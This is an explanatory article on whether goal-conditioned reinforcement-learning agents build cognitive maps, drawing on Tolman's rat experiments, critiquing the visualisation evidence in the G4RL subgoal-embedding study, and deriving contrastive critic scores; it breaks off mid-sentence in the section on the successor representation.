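# Do goal-conditioned reinforcement-learning agents build cognitive maps, and how can we tell?

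## What would it mean for a goal-conditioned agent to have a cognitive map?

A goal-conditioned agent is a computer program that learns, by trial and error, to reach whichever goal someone gives it. The goal may be a spot in a maze, a position for a robot arm or any other situation the program can bring about. A cognitive map, a term from psychology, is an internal representation of how places connect, which an animal or a person can use for goals and routes they have not practised. Some researchers now apply the term to goal-conditioned agents because the numbers an agent computes for different places sometimes form a pattern resembling the layout of its environment. Whether this pattern counts as a cognitive map depends on the definition, which psychologists have debated since the 1940s.

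### The agent and its parts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. At each time step the agent is in a *state*, its current situation, and takes an *action*, which leads to a new state. The environment returns a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its input into an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

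A goal-conditioned agent's policy takes both the state and a goal as input, whereas an ordinary policy takes only the state. A U-shaped corridor of seven cells illustrates the difference. Each cell has coordinates (column, row), with columns counted from the left and rows from the top.

```
A(0,0)    wall    G(2,0)
B(0,1)    wall    F(2,1)
C(0,2)   D(1,2)   E(2,2)
```

The agent moves one cell at a time and cannot pass the wall. At D, the correct action is to move left if the goal is A and right if the goal is G.

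In the simplest set-up, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) explains that this makes learning hard, because an agent that never reaches its goal gets no reward. A common remedy, hindsight experience replay, relabels failed attempts. If the agent set out for G but only reached E, training treats E as the goal. Many agents also have a *critic*, a second network that learns alongside the policy. The critic, written Q(s,a,g), estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s while pursuing goal g, and training pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

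These networks represent each state or goal as a vector, a list of numbers called its *embedding*. We can treat embeddings as points in space, and much of the discussion of cognitive maps in agents concerns the distances between them.

For distant goals, researchers often split the policy in two. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes a high-level policy (the planner) that takes the current state and the final goal and proposes a *subgoal* k steps ahead. A low-level policy (the controller) then picks the actions that lead there. If the agent is at A and its goal is G, the planner might propose C, then E, then G.

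The controller needs its own reward, and a common choice is minus the squared distance between the state it has just entered and the subgoal. Zhang and colleagues object that a straight path to the subgoal rarely exists, so the distance misrepresents progress. In the corridor, for example, suppose each cell's vector is its coordinates and the agent stands at A with G as its subgoal. The squared distance is 4 at A, then 5, 8, 5, 4 and 1 at B, C, D, E and F along the only open route. The first two correct steps lower the reward, and the agent does better than it would by standing still at A only when it reaches F.

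In a straight line, A is closer to G (distance 2) than to D (about 2.24). But the agent needs 6 steps to get between A and G, and only 3 between A and D. The length of the shortest route the agent can take is called the *graph distance*, because we can draw any such environment as a *state graph*, with a dot for each state and a line between states one step apart. An embedding that matches how the cells connect must put A further from G than from D.

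### Rats, mazes and the hippocampus

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a study of three groups of hungry rats that ran a maze once a day. One group always found food in the goal box, one never did, and the third found food only from day 11 on. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, the errors of the regularly rewarded rats fell steadily, while the rats that never got food improved only a little. The third group caught up almost at once, and Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows it level with the regularly rewarded rats from day 12 on.

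Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without food but did not use what they had learned until food gave them a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning, and teaching material such as Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* presents the experiment as the discovery that learning and performance are distinct. But the maze and the goal box stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show whether the rats could have found a different route.

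Clark Hull, Tolman's opponent, explained maze running as a chain of learned responses to stimuli, such as turning left at a particular corner. According to O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), he accounted for animals that know several routes to the same place by supposing that many experiences of different movements leading from one stimulus to one goal join into a "habit-family hierarchy". An animal with such a hierarchy can switch routes without having a map. The dispute lasted decades, and according to BrainFacts' *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, Hull's side dominated through the 1950s and 60s.

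Tolman's best-known evidence about routes came from the "sunburst maze" of 1946, which replaced the route the rats had learned with a fan of radiating paths. He used the phrase "cognitive map" two years later, in his paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". Textbooks tend to stop there, but *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* follows the later, more complicated work. It cites Bennett, who in 1996 thought the concept was no longer useful, and Benhamou, who in the same year wanted to drop the assumption that mammals can form such maps. Many philosophers and psychologists read the 1948 paper as Tolman's break with behaviourism, but Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, reads it as part of a continuing dispute among behaviourists.

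Work by John O'Keefe and his student Jonathan Dostrovsky linked the cognitive map to the brain. In 23 rats, they placed microelectrodes in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and recorded from 76 positions while the animals explored a small platform. At eight of those positions, The Psychologist reports, the electrodes recorded a full response only when the rat was in a particular part of the platform. Neurons that behave this way are now called place cells, and O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built a theory around them in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*.

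O'Keefe and Nadel found Tolman's use of the idea of a cognitive map "loose and ill-defined" and tried to define it more precisely. Their map is a set of place representations joined by the distances and directions between them. An animal forms the map by exploring, and can then head for places it cannot currently perceive and travel "by any available route". They contrasted this with route strategies such as "go to the light" or "turn right 90°" at a corner. On their theory, these habits strengthen a little with each use and interfere with one another when the same cue appears in two places. The map instead stores a cue all at once, and a repeated cue causes little confusion because each place has its own representation.

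### Routes, maps and graphs

An agent can be excellent at reaching goals using only stored routes. In the corridor, a table with the next move for each of the 42 pairs of a start and a different goal is enough to take the agent from any cell to any other by the shortest way. No entry records that B adjoins C, but someone who compared enough entries could work out the order of the cells. This is why theorists ask whether success at many goals implies a world model (a representation that predicts which state follows from a state and an action). Opening the wall cell between A and G shortens the trip from A to G from six steps to two, but an agent following the table still takes the long way.

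Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, likewise say that spatial memory becomes a map when it can be used to infer new routes and shortcuts from segments learned earlier. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* gives the example of a visitor who passes a coffee shop while wandering around an unfamiliar city and later wants to get there from the hotel. The visitor could retrace the whole walk, but one who has learned how the streets connect can take a shorter route they have never walked before.

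It is easy to mistake an agent that has memorised routes for one that has a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to given points in simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. In a side experiment, they trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It succeeded every time in that house, taking near-perfect shortest paths, but never succeeded in new houses. They say that this agent memorised the shortest paths. That may well be right, but its failure in new houses does not prove it, since a perfect map of one house is no help in another. To find out, one would have to change something inside the familiar house, such as closing a door.

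A map can be metric or topological. Baumann and Mallot compare a metric map to a satellite image, in which every place has coordinates and distances and angles are accurate. A topological graph is like a subway chart, which records what connects to what. In *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, Peer, Brunec and colleagues reserve "cognitive map" for the metric kind, call the other a "cognitive graph", and argue that people have both. Writers on goal-conditioned agents use the term "cognitive map" more loosely, usually to mean the graph.

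For the corridor, a faithful metric map is the drawing above, with A two units from G. A faithful graph is the chain from A to G. An embedding can capture the chain exactly by unrolling the corridor into a line, with A at 0 and G at 6. Straight-line distances between embeddings can only approximate some other layouts, such as four rooms in a ring, P, Q, R and S, where each room is one step from its neighbours and two from the room opposite. If P and R lie 2 apart and Q lies 1 from each, Q must be exactly halfway between them. S must be there too, so Q and S share a point although they are two steps apart.

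The two kinds of map are also hard to distinguish by behaviour. Warren and colleagues (2017) had people learn a virtual hedge maze with two invisible wormholes, which moved them instantly to another part of the maze. When the walls vanished and people had to walk straight to a remembered object, their headings bent towards the wormholes. Warren and colleagues took this as evidence that people had learned a graph rather than a metric map. Baumann and Mallot then fitted the same graph into a flat plane, distorting it where necessary, and the resulting metric map predicted people's headings as well as the graph did.

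### Four claims in one word

The claim that an agent has a cognitive map can mean that its representations contain a map-like structure, that this structure arose from learning, that the agent uses it to act, or that it helps the agent reach new goals and adapt when routes change. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Presence is the weakest requirement, met if the map's information is somewhere in the agent's representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses Tolman's term in this sense, for a grid layout read out of a language model's activations by a *decoder*, a separate model trained for the purpose. The decoder found the goal cell in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid. In the corridor, an embedding that left A closer to G than to D would count against presence. A decoder's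 failure to find the layout is weaker evidence, because the decoder may be too simple. In the language-model study, a linear decoder reached only 39.1% accuracy, and the paper's suggested explanation is that the layout is encoded non-linearly. False positives are also possible. Peer and colleagues point out that straight-line and path distances are correlated in most realistic environments, so an embedding can seem to track routes when it tracks only coordinates. Testing for this requires pairs like A and G, which are close in a straight line but far apart by path.

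The claim that an agent has learned a cognitive map fails if its designers supplied the map's structure, in the inputs or in the training target, or if an *untrained control*, the same network with random weights, shows that structure equally well. Zhang and colleagues' agent records which states it has passed between and then trains its subgoal embeddings to reproduce that record. The agent finds the connections by exploring, but the embeddings contain them because they were trained to reproduce them, so their presence isn't evidence that reaching goals produces them. By contrast, *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) describes a model that learned from observations and actions alone, without being given position or layout. Its learned connections included every true one in all four test environments. But the model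 is designed to store what it learns as a graph, so only the graph's contents were learned. O'Keefe and Nadel similarly believed that the brain comes equipped with a Euclidean framework, which exploration fills in.

An agent can also have a map without using it, as Tolman and Honzik thought their rats did until day 11. To show that an agent acts on its map, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the representation, hold all else fixed, and see whether behaviour changes. If it does not, that counts against the claim that the agent uses the map. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports such interventions on agents that learn navigation from recorded data. Replacing the learned goal embeddings with exact shortest-path representations, or in other experiments with random codes, made little difference to success. Making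 the same changes to the agent's observation of its own state more than doubled success in one large maze. So those agents gained little from map-like structure in the goal embedding, though they may still have a map elsewhere in the network.

The most demanding claim, and the closest to what Tolman, O'Keefe and Nadel had in mind, is that the map supports goals and routes the agent has not practised. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They say their results do not fully meet O'Keefe and Nadel's definition, which requires an agent to reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it starts. Failure in a changed maze would count against the claim, provided the agent has had a chance to notice the change. Suppose the wall cell between A and G opens and the agent walks through it once, from A to G. The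 best way from B to G now leads back through A and takes three steps instead of five. On its next trip, an agent with a usable map should turn round at B without having practised that route, whereas an agent with a table will still set off towards C, even if it has corrected its entry for A.

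## What did the study of subgoal embeddings show, and can pictures establish a map?

Zhang and colleagues describe the space of their agent's subgoal embeddings as a cognitive map, and their evidence is a set of pictures. Their method, G4RL (Graph-Guided subGoal representation Generation), is an add-on for agents that have a planner and a controller. It records the agent's movements in a state graph, trains a network to produce embeddings that fit the graph, and uses the embeddings to adjust the agent's rewards.

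### From a record of visits to an embedding

HRAC, an earlier method from a different research group, also addresses the problem that planners often propose subgoals too far away for the controller to reach in time. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. HRAC keeps a table of which visited states lie within k steps of each other, where k is the number of steps between one subgoal and the next. It then trains a network to place the embeddings of these pairs within a fixed distance of each other and those of all other pairs further apart. HRAC penalizes the planner for any subgoal beyond that distance. The extended version, *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), explains that computing exact shortest distances can be as hard as learning the best controller,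 whereas HRAC only has to determine whether a subgoal is within k steps.

G4RL uses a graph of 200 nodes instead of a table. Each node stores the spatial parts of a visited state, such as the robot's coordinates and arm angles. When the agent enters a state, G4RL looks for a stored node within a threshold distance (0.1 in the main maze task). If there is none, the state becomes a new node, and an edge of weight 1 joins it to the previous state's node. Otherwise, the closest node represents the new state, and the weight of the edge between that node and the previous state's node increases by 1. Once the graph has 200 nodes, each new node replaces the oldest one, and G4RL deletes the old node's edges.

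The graph therefore records where the agent has recently been, and it may cover little of the environment. The main maze measures 24 by 24 units. If the coordinates use the same units, 200 circles of radius 0.1 cover at most about 1% of the maze's area.

To get embeddings for states outside the graph, Zhang and colleagues train an encoder, E, a four-layer neural network that turns any state description into a vector. Their decoder is simply the inner product of two embeddings, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training minimizes the loss

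L = Σ [E(u)·E(v) − A(u,v)/max A]²

over pairs of nodes u and v. A(u,v) is the weight of the edge between them, or 0 if there is no edge, and max A is the largest weight in the graph. In the U-shaped corridor, where cells A to G form a chain, suppose the agent has crossed between A and B ten times, between F and G twice, and no other link more than ten times. The target for A and B is 1, the target for F and G is 0.2, and the target for any two cells that do not adjoin is 0.

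The encoder trains alongside the agent. It takes a training step only when enough of the graph has changed, and with the published settings about 40 replaced nodes are enough. The embeddings then add a term to each of the agent's two rewards:

- planner: task reward + 0.1 × E(s)·E(z)
- controller: −‖s′ − z‖² + 0.1 × E(s′)·E(z)

Here, s is the current state, z is the subgoal, and s′ is the state the controller has just entered. The planner receives more reward for choosing subgoals next to the current state, and the controller receives more reward for reaching states next to the subgoal.

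Zhang and colleagues introduced the graph because straight-line distance misleads the controller, but the controller's reward still includes the squared straight-line distance at full weight. In the corridor, an agent at A with G as its subgoal still loses reward on its first two correct steps. If the encoder fits every target exactly, the new term is 0 at A through E, which are not adjacent to G, and adds at most 0.1 at F. A real encoder will not fit exactly and may give intermediate values further out, but the loss does not train it to.

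### What the scores show

The experiments used a simulated robot, the "ant", in five tasks. In AntMaze, it must get within 5 units of a target, and its reward rises as its straight-line distance to the target falls. AntMaze-Sparse gives a reward only within 1 unit of the goal. In AntGather, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. In AntPush, it must push a block aside. Both AntPush and AntFall include moves it cannot undo.

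Zhang and colleagues added G4RL to four existing methods, HIRO, HRAC, HESS and HLPS. They tested each on some of the tasks and averaged every learning curve over 20 runs. In every comparison, the version with G4RL learned faster and ended with a better score. This was true even in AntMaze, AntPush and AntFall with images as the state, so the gains don't depend on giving the agent its coordinates. The main drawback is that G4RL roughly doubles the running time of the original method.

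Zhang and colleagues also tested the two reward terms separately, and using both gave the best results. The planner's term alone did better than the controller's term alone, especially where rewards were sparse. They think this is because the planner's term steers exploration towards subgoals the agent can reach. Judging from the corridor, another reason may be that the controller's term is too small and too local to correct the straight-line distance.

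These results don't show that the agents improved because the embedding has the right geometry. A bonus for nearby subgoals could help just by keeping the planner from setting subgoals the agent can't reach, and a bonus based on straight-line distance might do that too. The comparisons remove one or both reward terms, but none replaces the graph with an incorrect one. Training the encoder on only half the node pairs also had a negligible effect on success.

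The HRAC study came closer to the needed comparison. Zhang, Guo and colleagues ran HRAC with a perfect table, taken from the environment, of which states lie within k steps of each other. It did about as well as with the learned table. A variant did much worse when its network trained without a table, on pairs drawn directly from the agent's trajectories. This is modest evidence, with five runs per curve on three tasks, but it links performance to the quality of the adjacency information.

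### The pictures and the conclusions drawn from them

The pictures come from AntMaze. Zhang and colleagues collected the states the agent visited in episodes 2000, 4000 and 6000 and encoded each set with that episode's encoder. They then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using the standard methods PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

In the t-SNE plot for episode 2000, the points form a few chains. Zhang and colleagues infer that the graph consists of many isolated pieces and that the encoder "has not yet learned to understand the environment well". By episode 4000, the groups are less isolated. At episode 6000, the points spread more evenly across the plot, and they take this to mean that the encoder can organize the embeddings into a highly connected graph. They report the same trend, from scattered clusters to a more even spread, with all three methods.

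They also plotted trajectories from episodes 2000, 4000, 6000 and 8000 in both state space and embedding space, using colour to mark the time step. They conclude from the correspondence between the two sets of plots that the embeddings preserve which states connect to which, and that the subgoals guide the agent accurately and consistently towards the goal. They are a little more careful about cognitive maps, writing that the trend in the plots "aligns with" the objective of learning a space "functioning as a cognitive map", which they describe as an internal model that can inform planning.

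A later research proposal, Zhang's (2025) *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, makes the stronger claim that the embeddings "inherently reflect the true transition dynamics". This cannot hold for one-way moves, because the graph is undirected, so a step from u to v also counts as a step from v to u. Zhang and colleagues chose this design for environments where moves are reversible, and they acknowledge that they need more evidence from environments where moves are irreversible.

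### Would the same pictures appear without a map?

Finding connections in the embeddings shows only that the encoder has fitted its training target, and even a perfect fit would not guarantee a good map. Cells two steps apart and cells six steps apart have the same target, 0. Suppose the agent has crossed each of the corridor's six links equally often, so that every link has a target of 1. The following vectors, with one entry for each link, fit all pairs of different cells exactly:

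```
A = (1,0,0,0,0,0)
B = (1,1,0,0,0,0)
C = (0,1,1,0,0,0)
D = (0,0,1,1,0,0)
E = (0,0,0,1,1,0)
F = (0,0,0,0,1,1)
G = (0,0,0,0,0,1)
```

Adjoining cells share a single 1, so their inner product is 1, and all other pairs have an inner product of 0. But the squared distance from A to D is 3, while the squared distance from A to G is 2, so the embedding puts A closer to the far end of the corridor than to the middle, as the straight-line distances do. If the sum also includes each cell paired with itself, with a target of 0, no exact fit exists, but the best fit still puts A closer to G (squared distance 0.71) than to D (1.06).

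The example also shows a mismatch between the loss, which constrains inner products, and the plots, which PCA, t-SNE and UMAP normally build from the distances between vectors. Two vectors with an inner product of 0 are close together if both are short and far apart if both are long. A trained network may do better than these hand-made vectors, because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs and so may blend its local targets into something smoother, but this would have to be measured.

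The targets depend on how often the agent crosses each link as well as on the layout. If the agent has crossed one link 100 times and another once, the second link has a target of 0.01, almost the same as if there were no link. Treating it as a wall would add only 0.0001 to the loss for that pair.

Another problem is that the encoder receives coordinates. Neighbouring positions have similar coordinates, and even a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. An agent's successive embeddings as it walks through a maze will therefore form a continuous line under almost any encoder. This is enough to explain much of the resemblance between the two drawings of a trajectory. A picture of a trajectory that passes along both sides of a wall would be more informative, because positions on opposite sides have similar coordinates but can be many steps apart.

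Each panel shows the states from its own episode, so the panels also differ in more than the encoder. An agent that has trained for longer may go to more places, and the handful of chains at episode 2000 could be the track of an agent that covered little ground. Counting the connected parts of the stored graph is an easy way to check, without a picture, whether the graph was really in pieces at that point.

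The trained agent does not use the encoder, E, when it acts. The planner receives the state, the controller receives the state and the subgoal, and neither receives an embedding from E. The encoder affects them only through the rewards during training, so deleting it afterwards would not change the agent's behaviour. The policies may have developed map-like structure of their own, but plots of E's output cannot reveal it. Testing whether they use any such structure would require intervening on the policies.

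### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP choose a layout

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the plane along which they vary most. This can make two points look closer together than they are, but never further apart. A gap in a PCA plot is therefore real, but points that overlap may differ in directions the plot leaves out. Those directions can contain much of the variation. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, found that two dimensions captured 49% of the variance in a set of mouse brain cells but less than 6% in a set of human genotypes.

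t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) works differently. It first converts distances in the original data into probabilities. For each point xᵢ, the probability that it would pick xⱼ as a neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over all points except i. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. t-SNE sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, and the user chooses this number, the *perplexity*. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points n gives each pair a single value, Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

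On the page, where the points have positions yᵢ, t-SNE uses a different formula:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points. The algorithm then moves the points around to minimize

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Neighbours placed far apart have a large P and a small Q, so they add a lot to this total. Pairs with a P close to 0 add very little directly, wherever they lie. The layout therefore depends mostly on which points are neighbours, and the algorithm can arrange distant groups much more freely. It can also produce different layouts from different starting positions.

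UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) starts by joining each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP then adjusts the plot to minimize the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the plot's structure and that of the original data. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes its clusters more compact.

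### Features that the drawing method can create

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is one of the least reliable features, because σᵢ adapts to the local density. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) took two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and t-SNE made them look about the same size. UMAP also gave comparable sizes and densities to two clusters of 500 points with a tenfold difference in spread, as Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) showed in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*.

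Gaps between clusters can also mislead. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with well-separated clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. This is because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, and the distances now differ by only 4%, but the set of possible t-SNE layouts is exactly the same.

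This shift preserves the order of the distances, so such a plot may still show correctly which points are neighbours. But Bergam and colleagues also showed that plots become very unstable when all points are almost equally far apart. Starting from 200 equidistant points, they made changes of at most 1% and obtained strikingly different t-SNE plots. UMAP was also very unstable on the same data.

The arrangement of clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot may mean little. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes the clusters' relative positions as largely arbitrary. Wattenberg and colleagues give a t-SNE example with three clusters, where one pair was five times as far apart as another, but all three looked equidistant at low perplexity. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances well when each cluster had 50 points, but none of the values they tried did so when each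 had 200.

Two of their other examples bear on the G4RL plots. When they drew a knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2, two plots showed a closed loop and three showed it broken in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five plots agreed. They also drew 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions. The noise seemed to form clusters at a perplexity of 2 and looked suspiciously even at 30. So t-SNE can produce patterns like the separate chains of episode 2000 and the even spread of episode 6000 from data without the structure that Zhang and colleagues infer.

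An even spread of points is also an odd sign of success in a maze. Corridors form strips separated by walls, so a plot that showed the connections well should have some recognizable shape. The wider spread of points in later t-SNE and UMAP plots also means little, because both methods compute a new layout each time and distances on the page have no fixed meaning.

Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence is that PCA shows the same trend as t-SNE and UMAP. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) explains that t-SNE and UMAP can change the topology of data, for instance by splitting a connected shape, and that PCA is fundamentally different. If the three PCA panels share a scale, the embeddings probably did spread out during training. But all three methods were applied to the same embeddings, so their agreement cannot rule out that the agent was visiting more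 places or that the encoder was passing on coordinates. The embeddings would also spread out if training merely made the vectors longer.

Researchers disagree about how useful such plots are. Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, so badly that the plots are counterproductive even for exploring it. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that Chari and Pachter had used inadequate measures of quality. They accepted that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but found that the plots contain information about neighbours and classes.

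The two sides agree on distances, which matter most for a claim about maps. De Bodt and colleagues defend the plots as useful for generating hypotheses, but advise researchers to test those hypotheses independently and not to base definitive statements on a picture. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently use these plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data.

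### Controls that would turn the plots into a test

A better experiment would pass the same set of states through the encoders from episodes 2000, 4000 and 6000, such as a grid of positions covering the maze floor, with the robot in the same pose at each one. This would remove the effect of where the agent happened to go. Colouring each point by its position in the maze, or drawing the distances on the maze itself, would also help. For HRAC, Zhang, Guo and colleagues drew a heat map on the maze of the learned distance from the agent to each part of it, which avoids the distortions of laying out the embeddings in two dimensions.

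The simplest control is an untrained encoder, the same four-layer network with random weights. If its plots show the same smooth trajectories and even spread, those features come from the input coordinates, not from training. The runs that used images would be a good second case, because the encoder receives no coordinates in them.

Training an encoder on a shuffled graph would show whether the correct connections matter. The shuffled graph keeps the same 200 nodes and edge weights but connects the wrong pairs of nodes. A subtler version would join all nodes that are close in a straight line, even across a wall. An encoder trained on that graph would capture the positions but not the walls. These encoders could also supply the two reward terms while new agents train. If the agents improve as much with a wrong graph as with the right one, their improvement does not come from an accurate map.

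Each panel in the G4RL pictures shows a single encoder, even though the learning curves average 20 runs. Plotting several runs would show whether the trend is typical. With t-SNE and UMAP, it would also help to redraw the same embeddings with different starting positions and different perplexities or numbers of neighbours, since a break that appears in only some versions is probably an artefact.

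The most important step is to measure the embeddings in their original dimensions rather than in a plot. One measure is the rank correlation between embedding distance and graph distance. Another, which fits G4RL's own loss more closely, is to hide a tenth of the graph's edges during training and then compare inner products for two kinds of pair: those joined by a hidden edge, and those equally far apart in a straight line but separated by a wall. An encoder that has learned the layout should give the hidden pairs higher values. If it gives both kinds the same values, it is relying on position and has not learned where the walls are.

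## Why would learning to reach goals put connectivity into an embedding?

Zhang and colleagues' agent records its moves in a graph, so it can copy the graph's connections into an embedding. Most goal-conditioned agents keep no such record. But a critic that scores actions correctly for every goal must give actions low scores when the goal is just behind a wall and the way round is long, so its scores have to depend on how states connect. Contrastive reinforcement learning lets us work out this dependence exactly. It trains embeddings to distinguish states that follow a given state and action from states drawn at random.

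### Telling real futures from random ones

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a contrastive loss called InfoNCE and applied it to speech, images, text and simulated agents. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that losses of this kind are enough to train an agent to reach goals, without a separate reward.

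The algorithm picks a moment from recorded experience at which the agent was in state s and took action a. It then draws a delay of k steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor, so shorter delays are more likely. The state the agent was in k steps later is the *positive* example. Eysenbach and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which gives an average delay of 99 steps. The *negative* examples are states that followed other, randomly chosen moments.

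One network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s,a), and another turns a possible future state g into a vector ψ(g). The critic's score is their inner product, f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)·ψ(g). For a batch of N candidates x₁, …, x_N, one of which is the positive x⁺, the InfoNCE loss is

L = −log [ exp f(s,a,x⁺) / Σⱼ exp f(s,a,xⱼ) ]

averaged over many batches. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct candidate, so the loss is low when the real future has a much higher score than the others.

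The best possible scores follow from Bayes' rule. Let p(x|s,a) be the probability that x is the state after the random delay, and p(x) the probability of drawing x as a negative. If xᵢ is the positive, the probability of drawing this particular batch is p(xᵢ|s,a) times p(xⱼ) for each of the other candidates. Dividing by the product of all the p(xⱼ), which is the same whichever candidate is the positive, leaves

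rᵢ = p(xᵢ|s,a) / p(xᵢ)

The correct probability that xᵢ is the positive is therefore rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ. The network reaches the lowest loss when its own fraction equals this one, which requires exp f to be proportional to r. So the best score is

f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ] − log c(s,a)

It is the log of how many times more likely g is after this state and action than at random, minus a term that is the same for every candidate.

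Because the term c(s,a) can differ between actions, the action with the highest score may not be the one most likely to lead to the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty that pushes c towards 1. Their main method instead uses a loss that trains the model to classify each pair separately as real or random. The score that minimises this loss is the log ratio alone, without c. They prove that the exponential of this score is, up to a factor that depends only on the goal, the expected discounted reward for reaching g. Learning to recognise real futures therefore trains a critic, and the policy chooses actions with high scores.

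van den Oord and colleagues also presented InfoNCE as a way to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much the present reveals about the future. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator of it. The argument above doesn't rely on that interpretation.

### Why the scores follow the route

The loss depends on how long the agent takes to get from one position to another and doesn't use their coordinates. If two positions are a centimetre apart on either side of a wall, and the agent never gets from one to the other quickly, the second will rarely be the positive example for the first.

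In the U-shaped corridor, suppose the data come from a random walker that steps to a neighbouring cell at each move, choosing at random where it has two options. With γ = 0.9, and leaving actions out for simplicity, the ratios and best scores for a walker at A are:

```
future cell          A      B      C      D      E      F      G
times likelier      2.77   1.75   1.11   0.72   0.49   0.37   0.34
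log of the ratio    1.02   0.56   0.11  -0.33  -0.71  -0.99  -1.09
```

The scores decrease along the route, though by uneven amounts. G has the lowest score, even though its straight-line distance from A is shorter than D's. This target also gives more information than G4RL's, which is 0 for every pair of cells that aren't adjacent.

Predicting several steps ahead seems to matter in practice too. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, a simple classifier identified 28.5% of speech sounds using representations from a network trained to predict two steps (20 milliseconds) ahead, compared with 27.6% using those from an untrained network. Training the network to predict twelve steps ahead raised the figure to 64.6%.

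The inner product of ψ(g) and φ(s,a) must give the right score for every state and action, so ψ(g) has to summarise where g can be reached from quickly. F and G can be reached quickly from much the same cells, so they can have similar vectors, whereas A and G need different ones. Each embedding also has far fewer numbers (64 in most of Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments) than a large maze has states, so the networks cannot store a separate score for each pair.

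The loss does not, however, determine the straight-line distances between embeddings. Doubling the first entry of every ψ and halving the first entry of every φ leaves all the scores unchanged but moves the ψ vectors relative to one another, so two equally good critics can have different distances between their ψ vectors. Some versions of the method scale every vector to length 1, which rules out this change and makes a higher score equivalent to a smaller distance between φ and ψ. Even then, the score compares a φ with a ψ, so the loss does not directly constrain the distance between two ψ vectors.

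Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether the embeddings encode connectivity in a nine-room maze, where the agent received images. They fitted a linear regression to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal from φ(s,a). The error was lower with φ(s,a) than with features from a standard goal-conditioned agent or a random image network. The comparison with the random network shows that training added information about paths that the images did not already provide in a linear form.

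### The successor representation

The same quantity appears in older work without neural networks. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table of expected discounted future visits. For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix whose entry P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probabilities after two steps are the entries of P², after three steps P³, and so on. Adding them up, with later visits counting for less, gives

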